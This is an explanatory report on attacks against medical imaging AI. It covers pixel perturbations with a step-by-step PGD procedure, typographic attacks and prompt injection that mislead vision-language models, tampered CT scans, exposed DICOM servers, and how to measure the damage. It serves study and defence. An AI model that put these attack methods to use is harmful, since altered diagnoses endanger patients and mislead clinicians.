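# Attacks on medical imaging AI through pixels, embedded text and visual prompts, and how to rank the defences

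## Medical imaging models and the inputs they read

Medical imaging AI is software that takes an X-ray, a CT or MRI scan, a photograph of skin or a microscope slide and produces a finding, an outline or a written report. Older products mostly flag one condition or a short list of them, while newer ones also accept text and answer in sentences. Both can make errors when someone alters their inputs. An attacker can change pixel values by amounts too small to notice, write words into the image, supply false text alongside it, or draw an arrow that points to the wrong place. Pen marks, stickers and printed labels on ordinary clinical images can cause some of the same errors without an attacker. Which of these problems matter to a hospital depends first on the kind of model it runs, because different kinds accept different inputs.

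### Four kinds of model

A *fixed-function classifier* takes an image and returns scores for a list of findings that its developer chose in advance. In September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared one such product, DeepHealth's Chest XRay. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that it detects and localises suspected abnormalities on chest radiographs. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) lists lung nodules, pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and mediastinal abnormalities among them. Most radiology AI on sale still does a single task, according to *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency in Research Study* by Mosaic Clinical Technologies, though the company is developing the alternative and has an interest in the comparison.

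A *contrastive encoder* has no fixed list. It consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector (a long row of numbers). Training brings the vectors of matching images and captions close together. BiomedCLIP, a widely used medical example, learned from 15 million image and caption pairs in scientific articles. To classify an X-ray with it, the user writes one caption per candidate diagnosis and the software picks the caption whose vector lies nearest to the image's. Denner, Bujotzek and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Prompt Engineering for Vision Language Models in Radiology*, write this as

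s_i = cos(φ(I), ψ(T_i)),  P(i) = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

where φ(I) is the image vector, ψ(T_i) the vector of caption i, and P(i) the probability the model gives to that caption. Adding a new disease means adding a caption, with no retraining. The same vectors also serve for retrieval, since a hospital can look up the stored cases whose images lie closest to a new one.

A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images and text together and answers in text. Google's MedGemma 1.5 is an openly available example. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how an image encoder called MedSigLIP converts each picture, scaled to 896 × 896 pixels, into units that a language model processes along with the words of the prompt. The model accepts stacks of CT or MRI slices, earlier X-rays of the same patient, laboratory reports and health records. In Google's CT work, the prompt also included the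 indication, which is the doctor's reason for the scan. Google also trained the model to extract values from laboratory reports, and it scored 91 out of 100 on one set of them, up from 78 for the previous version. It can probably read text that appears on a radiograph too.

Google does not intend MedGemma for clinical use without further tuning, but similar products are coming to market. *딥노이드 “생성형 의료AI 상용화 시작”* (Herald Business, July 2026) reports the South Korean launch of M4CXR, an approved device that drafts a preliminary chest X-ray report in 2.3 seconds. In the United States, Aidoc (2026) announced that its own drafting tool had received a breakthrough designation, which speeds up FDA review but is not clearance.

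The fourth kind, a *promptable segmentation model*, takes an image plus a click or a box and returns the outline of whatever lies there. The best known is the Segment Anything Model (SAM). *Coupled or Independent?* (Paul, Shovo and colleagues, 2026) combines SAM with two of the other kinds in an experimental skin-cancer system. SAM produces an outline from one click at the centre of the photograph, the software crops the photograph around that outline, BiomedCLIP retrieves the five most similar past cases, and a VLM receives those cases and gives the final answer. A hospital that buys one product may therefore be running several models, each with its own weaknesses.

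### From the scanner to the model

When taking a chest X-ray, for example, the radiographer places a small lead "R" or "L" on the detector to mark the side, and its shadow becomes part of the image. The machine may add text to the image, such as "portable" or the time of exposure. It then saves the image as a DICOM file, the standard format for medical images, which contains a header and an array of pixels. The header has fields for the patient's name, age and sex, the body part, the projection and often a free-text description of the study. The file goes over the hospital network to the PACS, which stores and distributes images, and a routing rule forwards a copy to the AI server.

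The server reads a few header fields, for instance to confirm that the image is a frontal chest view, and converts the pixels to the brightness range and size the model requires. Deleting the header at this stage, as many anonymisation tools do, does not remove burned-in text, because that text is stored as pixels. A PACS can keep arrows and measurements as a separate layer that never reaches the model, but a screenshot or an export to an ordinary image format merges them into the picture.

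Resizing can determine whether text in an image affects the model. In an example from Paul and colleagues, lettering on a skin photograph was 2.6 pixels high when the software resized the whole frame for BiomedCLIP, but 9.1 pixels high when it cropped to the lesion first. The encoder's response to the meaning of added text rose sharply between text heights of 6 and 10 pixels. A label that has no effect in one installation can therefore be harmful in another that uses the same model. MedGemma's input is four times as wide and as high as the 224 × 224 pixels Paul and colleagues used, so small lettering is more likely to survive resizing.

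A VLM receives more than the image. Mosaic's investigational models take in the whole examination, the prior one and what the company calls relevant clinical context. RADIN Health (2026), a vendor of PACS software, says its platform runs character recognition on handwritten notes, prescriptions and reports and shows the results to the radiologist. If a hospital passes this text to a VLM, the words on a scanned referral letter become part of the model's input.

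| Input | On this chest X-ray | Models that take it in |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Lungs, heart, ribs | All four kinds |
| Burned-in text | The "R" marker, the word "portable" | All four as pixels; contrastive encoders and VLMs can also respond to its meaning |
| Drawn marks | An arrow at a nodule | All four, once merged into the pixels; segmentation models also take a click or box as coordinates |
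| Header fields | Age, sex, projection, study description | The surrounding software; a VLM if that software copies them into the prompt |
| The user's question | "Is there a pneumothorax?" | VLMs; contrastive encoders in the form of candidate captions |
| Retrieved records | Last year's X-ray and report, blood results, reason for referral | VLMs |

### How a written word can override an object

Evidence that an image model can respond to the meaning of burned-in text, and not just to its shape, goes back to CLIP, the general-purpose contrastive encoder that OpenAI announced in early 2021. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found that many of CLIP's internal units respond to a concept in any form. One fires for a photograph of a spider, for the printed word "spider" and for the comic-book hero Spider-Man. CLIP compresses a whole picture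 into a single vector, so objects and words both contribute to it, and a word can contribute more than an object. When an apple bore a handwritten note that read "iPod", CLIP classified it as an iPod, as The Decoder reported at the time. Goh and colleagues also overlaid a short text eight times, at fixed positions, on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. The word "trash" changed the top answer to "waste container" in 95.4% of them while altering under 8% of the pixels. The word "shark" succeeded in 62.2%, and dollar signs, meant to produce "piggy bank", in 36.4%. OpenAI named these typographic attacks and noted that they require only pen and paper.

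Those percentages come from a linear probe, a simple classifier with a fixed list of classes trained on top of CLIP's features. A fixed list of outputs therefore doesn't prove that a classifier is safe if the model underneath has learned to recognise written words. DeepHealth built Chest XRay on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data before being adapted to a task, so buyers have good reason to ask whether that data included captions or reports.

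Models released after the original CLIP still have this weakness. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) took 1,162 photographs of everyday objects beside handwritten notes bearing an unrelated word, and made each model choose between the object and the word. One of OpenAI's CLIP encoders chose the object 99.2% of the time when the words were covered and 33.9% when they were visible. The drop varied widely among VLMs. GPT-4o lost less than three percentage points, but Gemma 3 4B fell from 97.2% to 58.1%. MedGemma 1.5 shares Gemma 3 4B's architecture, so this result is reason enough to test it. The figure itself does not transfer, because MedGemma has a different image encoder and medical training.

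Medical training does not remove the effect in contrastive encoders either. Paul and colleagues measured how far added text shifts an image's vector towards the meaning of that text, beyond the shift for unrelated phrases of similar length. BiomedCLIP scored 0.37 and general CLIP 0.27, while an overlay of the same size and contrast with no diagnostic content scored 0.04. The comparison covered only three encoders, so BiomedCLIP's higher score may be due to chance. Another possible cause is the "R" markers found throughout X-ray training data. *Dyslexify* (2025) found that text was easier to detect in the internal signals of an X-ray encoder than in those of a skin-lesion encoder, and suggests that these markers may be responsible.

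### The attack families and their names

A **pixel perturbation** is a small computed change to many pixel values, meant to alter the model's output without anyone noticing. The perturbation budget, ε, is the most any pixel value may change, so |x′ − x| ≤ ε for every pixel, where x is the original value and x′ is the new one. The attacker usually computes the change from a model's gradients. The common names for attacks reflect the knowledge they require. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the model itself. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the outputs. In a *transfer* attack, the attacker computes the change on one model and uses it against another, such as the hospital's.

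A **typographic attack** is readable text placed in an image that changes the model's output. The text may state a falsehood, such as a wrong diagnosis, or give an order. An order hidden in material that the model should only process is a **prompt injection**. It can be in a referral letter as easily as in an image, so the two categories only partly overlap. False text accompanying the image, such as an invented history or an earlier report with the wrong conclusion, may also do harm without containing an order.

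An **incidental label** is text or a mark that someone put on the image for ordinary clinical reasons but that misleads the model. Keeping intruders off the network doesn't prevent this, because the label comes from routine clinical work.

A **visual prompt** is a wordless mark or selection, such as an arrow, circle, box or click, that directs a model to a region of an image. Denner and colleagues use the term this way. They drew arrows, boxes and circles on chest X-rays to improve a model's answers, but the same mark in the wrong place could mislead it. The term has two other uses in the literature. Clusmann and colleagues tested several VLMs on medical images with text written into them and called their method visual prompt injection, but it is a typographic attack because it adds words. Machine-learning engineers also use "visual prompt" to mean a learned input pattern, which is a set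 of numbers added to the image or to the model's first layers and adjusted in training until a frozen model does a new task well. A clinician would not draw or recognise such a pattern. It is mathematically similar to a pixel perturbation, but it is optimised to serve the model's owner.

### Measuring the damage

Suppose a test set has 100 images that each contain one lesion and 100 that contain none. On clean images, the model misses 20 lesions and raises 10 false alarms. Under an attack designed to make it output "no lesion", it misses 60 lesions and still raises 10 false alarms.

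| Measure | Share counted | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Lesion images in which the model reports a lesion | 80% | 40% |
| Lesion miss rate | Lesion images in which it reports none | 20% | 60% |
| Specificity | Lesion-free images that it calls clear | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy | All images that it gets right | 85% | 65% |

Accuracy is the least informative of these measures because it depends on how rare the disease is. If the test set had 900 lesion-free images instead of 100, and specificity stayed the same, accuracy would fall only from 89% to 85% when the share of lesions the model missed rose from 20% to 60%.

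The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wanted, and it depends on which images are counted. Over all 100 lesion images, the attack succeeded 60 times, a rate of 60%. But the model would have missed 20 of those lesions without the attack. If all 20 stay missed, the attack caused 40 new errors among the 80 lesions the model had found, a rate of 50%. The gap between the two rates widens as the model gets worse. For a model that misses 50 lesions on clean images and 60 under attack, the first method still gives 60%, but the second gives 10 out of 50, or 20%. The second method also needs results for each image, because an attack can happen to make the model find lesions it had missed. If the first model found 5 of its 20 missed lesions under attack, the same total of 60 misses would include 45 new errors out of 80, or 56%.

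Counting the lesion-free images inflates the figure further. The model correctly calls 90 of them clear, which is also the answer the attacker wanted, so including them gives 150 "successes" in 200 attempts, or 75%. Paul and colleagues avoid this by scoring an attack only where the true diagnosis contradicts its target. Goh and colleagues partly avoided it by not crediting the attack when CLIP had already given the target class, but they kept all 1,000 photographs in the denominator, and CLIP had classified only 74.2% of those correctly before text was added.

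## Who can alter an image before the model sees it

An attack that works in a laboratory threatens a hospital only if someone can get the altered input to the hospital's model. Many people and machines handle a medical image before software reads it, and some of those people could alter it by marking it with a pen.

### Along the image's path

The first opportunity to alter an image comes before any file exists. Laboratory staff write on glass slides, surgeons draw on skin, and patients can write on their own bodies. Any marks in view of the camera or slide scanner become part of the image. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical ophthalmologist who fixes a computed pattern to the lens of a retinal camera so that an outside company's software reads every eye as diseased. The researchers tested such patterns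 only by pasting them into image files. One common safeguard, recording a digital fingerprint of each picture at the moment of capture, would not detect this attack because the camera would record the tampered picture as the original.

At a CT or MRI scanner, a workstation, typically a Windows PC, creates the file, so whoever controls that PC can change both pixels and header. Some header fields come from the schedule, where an administrative assistant enters the patient's details. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, describe the assistant doing this on a PC with access to both e-mail and the PACS network. An outsider could get in by sending that assistant a phishing message. Scanners can also be attacked directly. In 2018 the US Department of Homeland Security disclosed flaws in a line of Philips CT scanners, including fixed passwords, that took little skill to exploit. According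 to *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020), imaging systems had the most security issues of any connected medical devices in use.

Many images come from outside the hospital. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, point out that scans from an external radiologist arrive on an unprotected CD or DVD, or through a server whose protection varies. Staff at the outside clinic can alter the file before the hospital imports it into its own PACS, and so can a patient who carries the disc home first. Even good security on the hospital network cannot prevent these changes.

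Inside the hospital, an intruder can reach the most scans through the PACS. Someone who controls its server, or the cable that feeds it, can alter every scan that passes through, while someone who controls one radiologist's computer can alter only the scans viewed there. The DICOM network protocol has a command for storing images on a server, but the standard does not require the sender to prove its identity. Machines do send a name when they connect, but it is sent as plain text and anyone can copy it.

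The remaining entry points matter mainly for VLMs. If a doctor uses a VLM through a web page, a malicious browser extension can rewrite the prompt as it leaves the computer, as Clusmann and colleagues note. With a cloud service, the provider's staff and systems could also change the input. In the operating theatre, the weak point is the link between the endoscope's video unit and the computer that runs the model. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, simulated attacks on this link using recorded surgical video. False text that stayed on screen for most or all of a clip generally did much more harm than text that appeared briefly, so an attacker would do best to control the link for some time. Patients who upload their own photographs control the whole file, including any words in the picture.

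### Imaging servers on the open internet

An attacker can sometimes reach imaging servers over the internet, without entering the building or the hospital network. For *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet in January 2026 for servers that answer DICOM requests. After removing decoys and other false positives, which made up 39% of the apparent total, they found 3,979. None used encryption or required authentication, and 1,551 had known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely. About half showed no sign of maintenance over the next five months, and warning the owners led to only modest improvement.

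In *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, Huq and Alves found a similar total of 3,627 servers, using a commercial index of internet-connected devices in November and December 2025. Cloud platforms hosted 31% of them, and only five servers used the port reserved for encrypted DICOM traffic. Huq and Alves's employer sells security products, but their figure is credible because it is close to the academic count.

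Other published counts differ in method or scope. Rapid7's *Your MRI is Online* (2026) found just over 30 systems in the United Kingdom, compared with 75 in Huq and Alves's data. Rapid7 checked only port 104, which accounted for 44% of the servers that Huq and Alves found worldwide, so the two counts are compatible. The 1.2 million in Modat's *Exposed to the Bare Bone* (2025) includes healthcare devices and systems of every kind. Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 DICOM servers with a quick search for their 2019 paper, but because the methods differ, the later totals are not good evidence that the number has doubled.

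The counts also do not prove that strangers can alter patients' scans. For ethical reasons, Yaben and colleagues only opened a connection and checked that the server replied. Huq and Alves did not contact the servers. Some servers may hold no clinical images or may refuse to store new ones. Even if a server stores a planted image, the image reaches a model only if the hospital's routing rules send it there. An exposed server still deserves urgent attention because it endangers patient records whether or not the hospital uses AI.

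### What each attack requires

The table lists the access each attack family needs. "Write access" means the ability to change the image file or the data in transit.

| Attack | Model weights | Repeated queries | Write access to one image | Is a pen enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel perturbation, white-box | The hospital's model | No | Yes | No |
| Pixel perturbation, transfer | A similar model | No | Yes | No |
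| Pixel perturbation, black-box | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computed patch placed in view of the camera | The hospital's model or a similar one | No | No | No, it takes a printer |
| Typographic attack | No | No | Sufficient | Yes, on skin, a slide or a label |
| False text beside the image | No | No | No, but the attacker must reach the record or the prompt | Yes, on a letter that the hospital scans |
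| Misleading arrow, circle or box | No | No | Sufficient | Yes, on skin or a slide |
| False click or box coordinates | No | No | No, but the attacker must control the viewing software | No |
| Rewritten scan | No | No | Yes, plus software that generates realistic tissue | No |

The requirement for a "similar model" is fairly easy to meet. Finlayson and colleagues observed that most successful medical classifiers at the time started from the same few pretrained networks, and that developers often publish the design. An attacker could therefore train a stand-in at home. Openly available models such as MedGemma probably make this easier, since anyone can download the weights on which a commercial product might be based.

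A pixel perturbation still requires more work from the attacker than a typographic attack. The attacker must compute the perturbation, put it into the digital file and hope it survives any resizing. Text stays readable after printing and photography, and Clusmann and colleagues used it to change the answers of commercial VLMs without access to the models' internals. Practising on the target model would help an attacker choose effective wording, but the attack can work without practice.

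### Rewriting the scan itself

Someone with write access can also change the anatomy that the scan shows. Mirsky and colleagues built software that adds lung tumours to CT scans or removes them. It cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks the centre, and uses a neural network to fill the gap with tissue that matches its surroundings. One network, trained on cubes containing nodules at least 10 mm across, fills the gap with a tumour. Another, trained on cubes with only tiny benign nodules, fills it with tissue that looks healthy. The training scans came from a free public collection. The process is automatic, so malware could run it inside a computer network with no internet connection, before a radiologist reads the scan.

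To find out whether an outsider could get that far, the researchers tested a hospital's radiology department with its permission. One of them entered at night after cleaners had opened the doors and placed a small computer between the CT scanner's workstation and the PACS network. Installation took 30 seconds, and the team could then control the device from the waiting room, about 20 metres away. They scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images. The scanner's system sent the images twice, once without encryption and once over a connection that should have been encrypted but carried readable data. Within ten minutes the device had also collected the passwords of more than 27 staff. The supplier of the hospital's PACS software, which had over 2,000 installations, told the team that its customers did not usually encrypt this traffic.

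In a separate experiment, three radiologists with two, five and seven years' experience read 100 scans, 70 of them altered. They read the first 80 without being told that any scans had been altered. A lung-cancer detection program that had won a major competition in 2017 also analysed these scans.

| Scans in the blind trial | Number | Wrong readings by the three radiologists | Wrong readings by the software |
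|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer added | 30 | 89 of 90 | 30 of 30 |
| Cancer removed | 30 | 81 of 90 | 26 of 30 |
| Unaltered, with cancer | 10 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Unaltered, without cancer | 10 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 10 |

These counts come from the paper's detailed results. Its summary figures for removal are higher (94% in one place, 95.8% in another). Its claim that the alterations completely fooled the software omits four scans in which the program still found cancer. These discrepancies hardly affect the conclusion. The radiologists judged that a third of the added tumours called for immediate surgery or biopsy.

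The researchers then explained the attack and asked the same radiologists to look for it in the other 20 scans. The warning helped a little with added tumours, which still fooled the radiologists 60% of the time according to the paper's introduction and 70% according to its results section. For removed tumours, the figures were 87% and 90%. With only five scans of each type, none of these figures is precise. The radiologists also began to suspect genuine tumours, which is a drawback of relying on vigilance. Cruder editing was much easier to spot. When the team pasted ready-made tumours into ten scans, one radiologist identified all ten but also called three of ten real cases fake.

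The experiment has gaps. It included only three radiologists, the hospital test used a dummy, and no altered scan passed through the hospital's normal reading process. The software is also old. A newer model would probably do better on ordinary scans, but that would not protect the patient, because a good model would detect the tumour shown in the altered scan. Training a model to resist pixel perturbations would not help either, because the model is working correctly on a scan that someone has altered.

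An attacker who can rewrite a scan may not need to attack the model. A perturbation that makes software overlook a tumour leaves the tumour visible to the radiologist, who may catch the error, whereas a rewritten scan misleads the radiologist too. Attacking only the model makes more sense when the software acts without a human reader, or when the image must pass a later inspection. It also suits an attacker who lacks the skill to generate realistic tissue but can type a line of text.

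Digital signatures guard more directly against rewritten files. The DICOM standard lets a scanner sign each image so that later changes can be detected, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a PACS use the feature. A signature cannot reveal a pen mark or sticker that was present when the scanner took the image.

### Motives and the record of real attacks

Billing fraud is the most fully argued motive. Finlayson and colleagues note that American insurers pay according to diagnosis and often demand a test result as proof, and they expect insurers to start asking for an algorithm's confirmation too. Anyone who could influence that algorithm unnoticed could then influence payments. Submitting another patient's scan would be simpler, but X-rays and retinal photographs are almost as individual as fingerprints, so a check against earlier images could expose the swap. A pixel perturbation preserves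 those individual features. In a borderline case, even an expert reviewer would struggle to prove that the diagnosis was wrong.

Medical fraud is a real problem. One estimate put its cost in the United States as high as $272 billion in 2011, and a court sentenced a Florida dermatologist to 22 years in prison after more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. The use of altered images to deceive an algorithm is conjecture, and it depends on insurers or regulators giving software a deciding role. If they do, others besides doctors could gain from altering images. An insurer might suppress mild diagnoses to avoid paying for surgery, and a drug company might make tumours appear to shrink in a trial. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that patients could also alter their own scans to support a disability claim, which would not require any AI.

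Extortion is well documented in health care. In 2024, ransomware attacks on Ascension Health and Change Healthcare forced hospitals to cancel procedures, divert ambulances and return to paper records. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) describes radiology departments as particularly vulnerable. These criminals lock systems or steal data. Mirsky and colleagues describe a hypothetical variation in which the attacker alters a few scans and demands payment to reveal which ones. Attackers can already make money by locking the whole archive, which takes less work.

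There is less evidence for sabotage through images. Clusmann and colleagues point to growing political cyber warfare, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that states might disrupt medical services during a conflict. Mirsky and colleagues imagine someone adding a tumour to a political candidate's scan so that the candidate withdraws. These are reasons to think that capable attackers exist, but they don't show that any have altered a scan.

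Insiders are better defined by their access than by their motive, since an employee may act for money, revenge or an outside employer. Mirsky and colleagues cite a 2018 report by the telecommunications company Verizon that attributed 56% of cyberattacks on health care to insiders. The figure is not specific to imaging, but insiders already have much of the access listed in the table.

These four research teams attacked imaging models only in experiments. Their results do not show whether anyone has maliciously attacked a clinical imaging model, so the frequency of such attacks is unknown and should not be entered in a risk assessment as zero. A real attack could easily go unnoticed. In the blind CT trial, only one radiologist remarked on anything odd, which was some noise where the software had removed a tumour.

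Monitoring exposed servers doesn't fill the gap. Yaben and colleagues ran decoy DICOM servers for 324 days and found that most visitors who tested the connection never took data. They suspect that skilled intruders recognised the decoys and left, so the logs are weak evidence of how intruders behave on a real server. New software flaws also continue to appear. In November 2026, Yesil reported in *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* that a widely used PACS product had been recalled over a critical security flaw. The recall doesn't show whether anyone used the flaw to change an image.

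### Which models regulators have authorised

How much each attack matters in practice also depends on which models hospitals use. The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries when it was updated on 4 September 2026, 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Nearly all came through 510(k), a streamlined route in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 1,376 of 1,430 devices had taken this route by the end of 2025.

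Most products have a fixed function, but some are now built on a foundation model. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* traces the change to a rib-fracture tool from Aidoc that the FDA cleared in December 2024. By early 2026 Aidoc also had clearance for tools that check for up to 11 conditions in one workflow. These tools flag urgent cases from a fixed list of findings. Because they do not answer open-ended questions, they lack the most obvious route for an injected instruction, but they may still be open to other typographic attacks.

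Generative VLMs were further from routine authorisation in the United States in early 2026. In *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*, Hall (2026) reported in March that Cognita Chest X-Ray, made by a unit of Mosaic, was apparently the first generative AI model in radiology to receive a breakthrough designation, which falls short of clearance. South Korea, by contrast, has approved M4CXR. Both are specialised radiology products, unlike general-purpose VLMs such as GPT-4o.

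Hospitals cannot tell from the FDA's list whether any authorised device contains a general-purpose VLM. The FDA describes the list as incomplete, and in mid-2025 it was still exploring ways to tag devices built on foundation models. A hospital therefore has to ask each vendor which model a product contains and what text reaches that model. It should also find out whether staff paste images into public chatbots, because those chatbots can influence care without appearing on any list of authorised devices.

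## Judging the risk from pixel-level noise

A pixel perturbation is harder to prepare than a false label, but a radiologist may not notice it. The risk to a hospital depends on how much damage the attack does in realistic conditions, where the attacker may not have the hospital's model and software may resize the image before it reaches the model.

### Why small changes add up

The simplest case is a model that multiplies each pixel value x_i by a fixed weight w_i and adds up the results to get a score, s = w·x. If the attacker changes pixel i by δ_i, the score changes by Σ w_i δ_i. The perturbation budget lets each δ_i be anything from −ε to +ε, and the choice for one pixel doesn't restrict the choice for any other. The best strategy is therefore to raise every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and lower every pixel that has a negative weight by ε. Each pixel then contributes ε|w_i|,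 and the largest possible change in the score is

max Σ w_i δ_i = ε Σ |w_i|

A greyscale image of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 values, each from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If the weights have an average size of 0.001 and ε is 4/255, or four grey steps in an 8-bit image, computed noise shifts the score by 4/255 × 50,176 × 0.001, or about 0.79. If every pixel instead moves by the same amount in a random direction, most of the contributions cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical shift is then 4/255 × 0.001 × √50,176, or about 0.0035, which is 224 times smaller. This is why a model can cope well with a grainy image and still fail on computed noise of the same strength.

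The ratio of 224 is the square root of the number of pixels, so larger images give the attacker a greater advantage over chance. For a linear model with MedGemma's 896 × 896 input, the ratio would be 896.

A shift of 0.79 would fool this model on some images but not all. If the score is the logarithm of the odds of disease, the shift can lower a probability of 60% to 41%, but it lowers 95% only to 90%. Real networks turned out to be far more sensitive than the model in this example.

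### How projected gradient descent works

A neural network's output is not a simple weighted sum, but it behaves roughly like one when the changes are small. The gradient then takes the place of the weights. It gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter, where the loss is a number that is high when the model's answer is wrong. The fast gradient sign method takes one step of size ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, because the gradient changes as the image changes. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, write each step as

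x^t = Π_ε( x^(t−1) + α · sign(∇_x L(h(x^(t−1)), y)) )

where h is the model, y the correct answer, L the loss, α the step size and Π_ε the operation that keeps the image within the budget. The procedure is as follows.

1. Start with the original image and add random noise within the budget.
2. Work out, for every pixel, whether raising or lowering its value would increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel by α in that direction.
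4. If any pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new image.

An attacker limited to changing each pixel by at most four grey levels can move a pixel from 120 to anywhere between 116 and 124. To get one particular wrong answer, the attacker lowers the loss for that answer instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

An attacker who has neither the model nor a stand-in for it can estimate the gradient by submitting two versions of an image that differ by a slight trial pattern and comparing the scores the model returns. Each comparison reveals only a little about the gradient, so this takes many queries.

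### Early experiments on classifiers

Finlayson and colleagues trained separate classifiers to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, pneumothorax on chest X-rays and melanoma in skin photographs. All three used ResNet-50, a common convolutional network (a design that analyses an image by combining small local features). The researchers ran 20 iterations of PGD, limiting the change to each pixel to ε = 0.02, or about five grey steps. For the transfer attack, they computed the noise on a separately trained network of the same design. They also tested visible patches, which cover part of the image and can change its pixels by any amount.

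| Input | Accuracy, retina | Accuracy, chest X-ray | Accuracy, skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, transfer | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Computed patch, transfer | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch taken from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The last row is a control, for which the researchers took the patch from the image that the model had classified most confidently as the attacker's target class. This patch did much less harm than a computed patch of the same size, so covering part of the picture explains little of the computed patch's damage. The transfer results are close to a best case for the attacker, because the stand-in model had the same design as the model under attack.

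Ma and colleagues studied the same three kinds of image and found that attacks on them needed smaller changes than attacks on everyday photographs. They suggest this is because biological texture gives the network many regions where a slight change affects its output, and because networks designed for huge photograph collections are larger than a medical task needs, which makes their loss change more steeply.

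A pathology study gave the first sign that the choice of network might help. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet and a vision transformer to tell three types of kidney cancer apart on microscope slides. A transformer divides the image into small squares and learns how they relate to one another. They trained both networks on 897 patients and tested them on 249 from another hospital. They measured performance with the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Both networks scored 0.96 on clean images. Under the strongest of three PGD attacks, the ResNet fell to 0.429 and the transformer only to 0.827. On the harder task of distinguishing two types of stomach cancer, the same attack cut the ResNet's score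 from 0.782 to 0.000, which means it ranked every pair of cases the wrong way round.

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues recommended transformers for commercial pathology software because of these results, but the attacks were very weak. Their largest budget was ε = 0.0015, which is less than half a grey step if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Saving the attacked image as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase the attack by rounding every pixel back to its original value. When the researchers raised ε to 0.1, or about 25 grey steps, the transformer's advantage almost disappeared, with PGD succeeding on 61% of image tiles for the transformer and 64% for the ResNet. They tested nothing between those two strengths, where most budgets in later work fall.

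### One pattern for many images and models

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, showed that transformers are also vulnerable to transfer attacks. They computed one fixed noise pattern and added it to every image, instead of computing new noise for each one. They optimised the pattern to make the model's internal description of each altered image as different as possible from that of the original. While optimising, they randomly hid parts of the pattern and of the model's internal signals, which kept the pattern from relying on the quirks of one model. Computing the pattern took about 13 minutes and 900 images.

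The researchers computed the pattern on one pathology foundation model, UNI2-h, and tested it on colon tissue from patients whose images they had not used. The accuracy of a simple classifier on top of UNI2-h fell from 97.4% to 12.3%, roughly what guessing among nine tissue types would give. The same pattern reduced accuracy from 97.2% to 25.5% with Virchow2 and from 96.4% to 48.7% with Prov-GigaPath, although the researchers had not used either model to compute it. On another set of images, it also reduced the accuracy of two convolutional networks, from 92.8% to 46.9% and from 83.1% to 20.0%. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect.

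A fixed pattern makes the attack more practical, since malware could add it to every image without analysing any of them. Noise computed for a single image is more effective on that image but almost useless on others. In the same study, it reduced accuracy to 0% on the images it was made for but left accuracy at 95% on new ones.

Some details make the result less alarming. The attack could change each pixel by up to 20 grey levels, and although Wang and colleagues call the pattern nearly invisible on the colon images, they describe clear visual changes on a second collection. The models classified small squares of tissue, and the damage was smaller in a system that reads entire slides. When the researchers targeted the image encoder in SlideChat, a VLM for pathology, its overall accuracy fell only from 54.2% to 49.1%, although its accuracy in judging whether oestrogen receptors were present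 fell from 79.3% to 60.6%. They also added the pattern after cutting the slide into squares, so someone tampering with the scanner would have to predict where the software makes those cuts or find a pattern that works at any position.

### Experiments on vision-language models

A VLM sees the picture through an image encoder, so noise that disrupts the encoder can change the written answer. *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes attacks on two sizes of MedGemma and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL that did not use the models' weights. The researchers gave the models multiple-choice medical questions and altered the images slightly, guided by the scores each model assigned to its possible next words. These changes turned more than 40% of initially correct answers into wrong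 ones.

The attack worked less well when the researchers could change only brightness and not colour, which suggests that greyscale X-rays and CT scans are harder to attack this way. It also needed the model's next-word scores, which a product that returns only a finished report does not provide. Changing a model's choice among a few lettered options is probably easier than changing a report's conclusion, so the 40% figure should not be applied to report-writing software.

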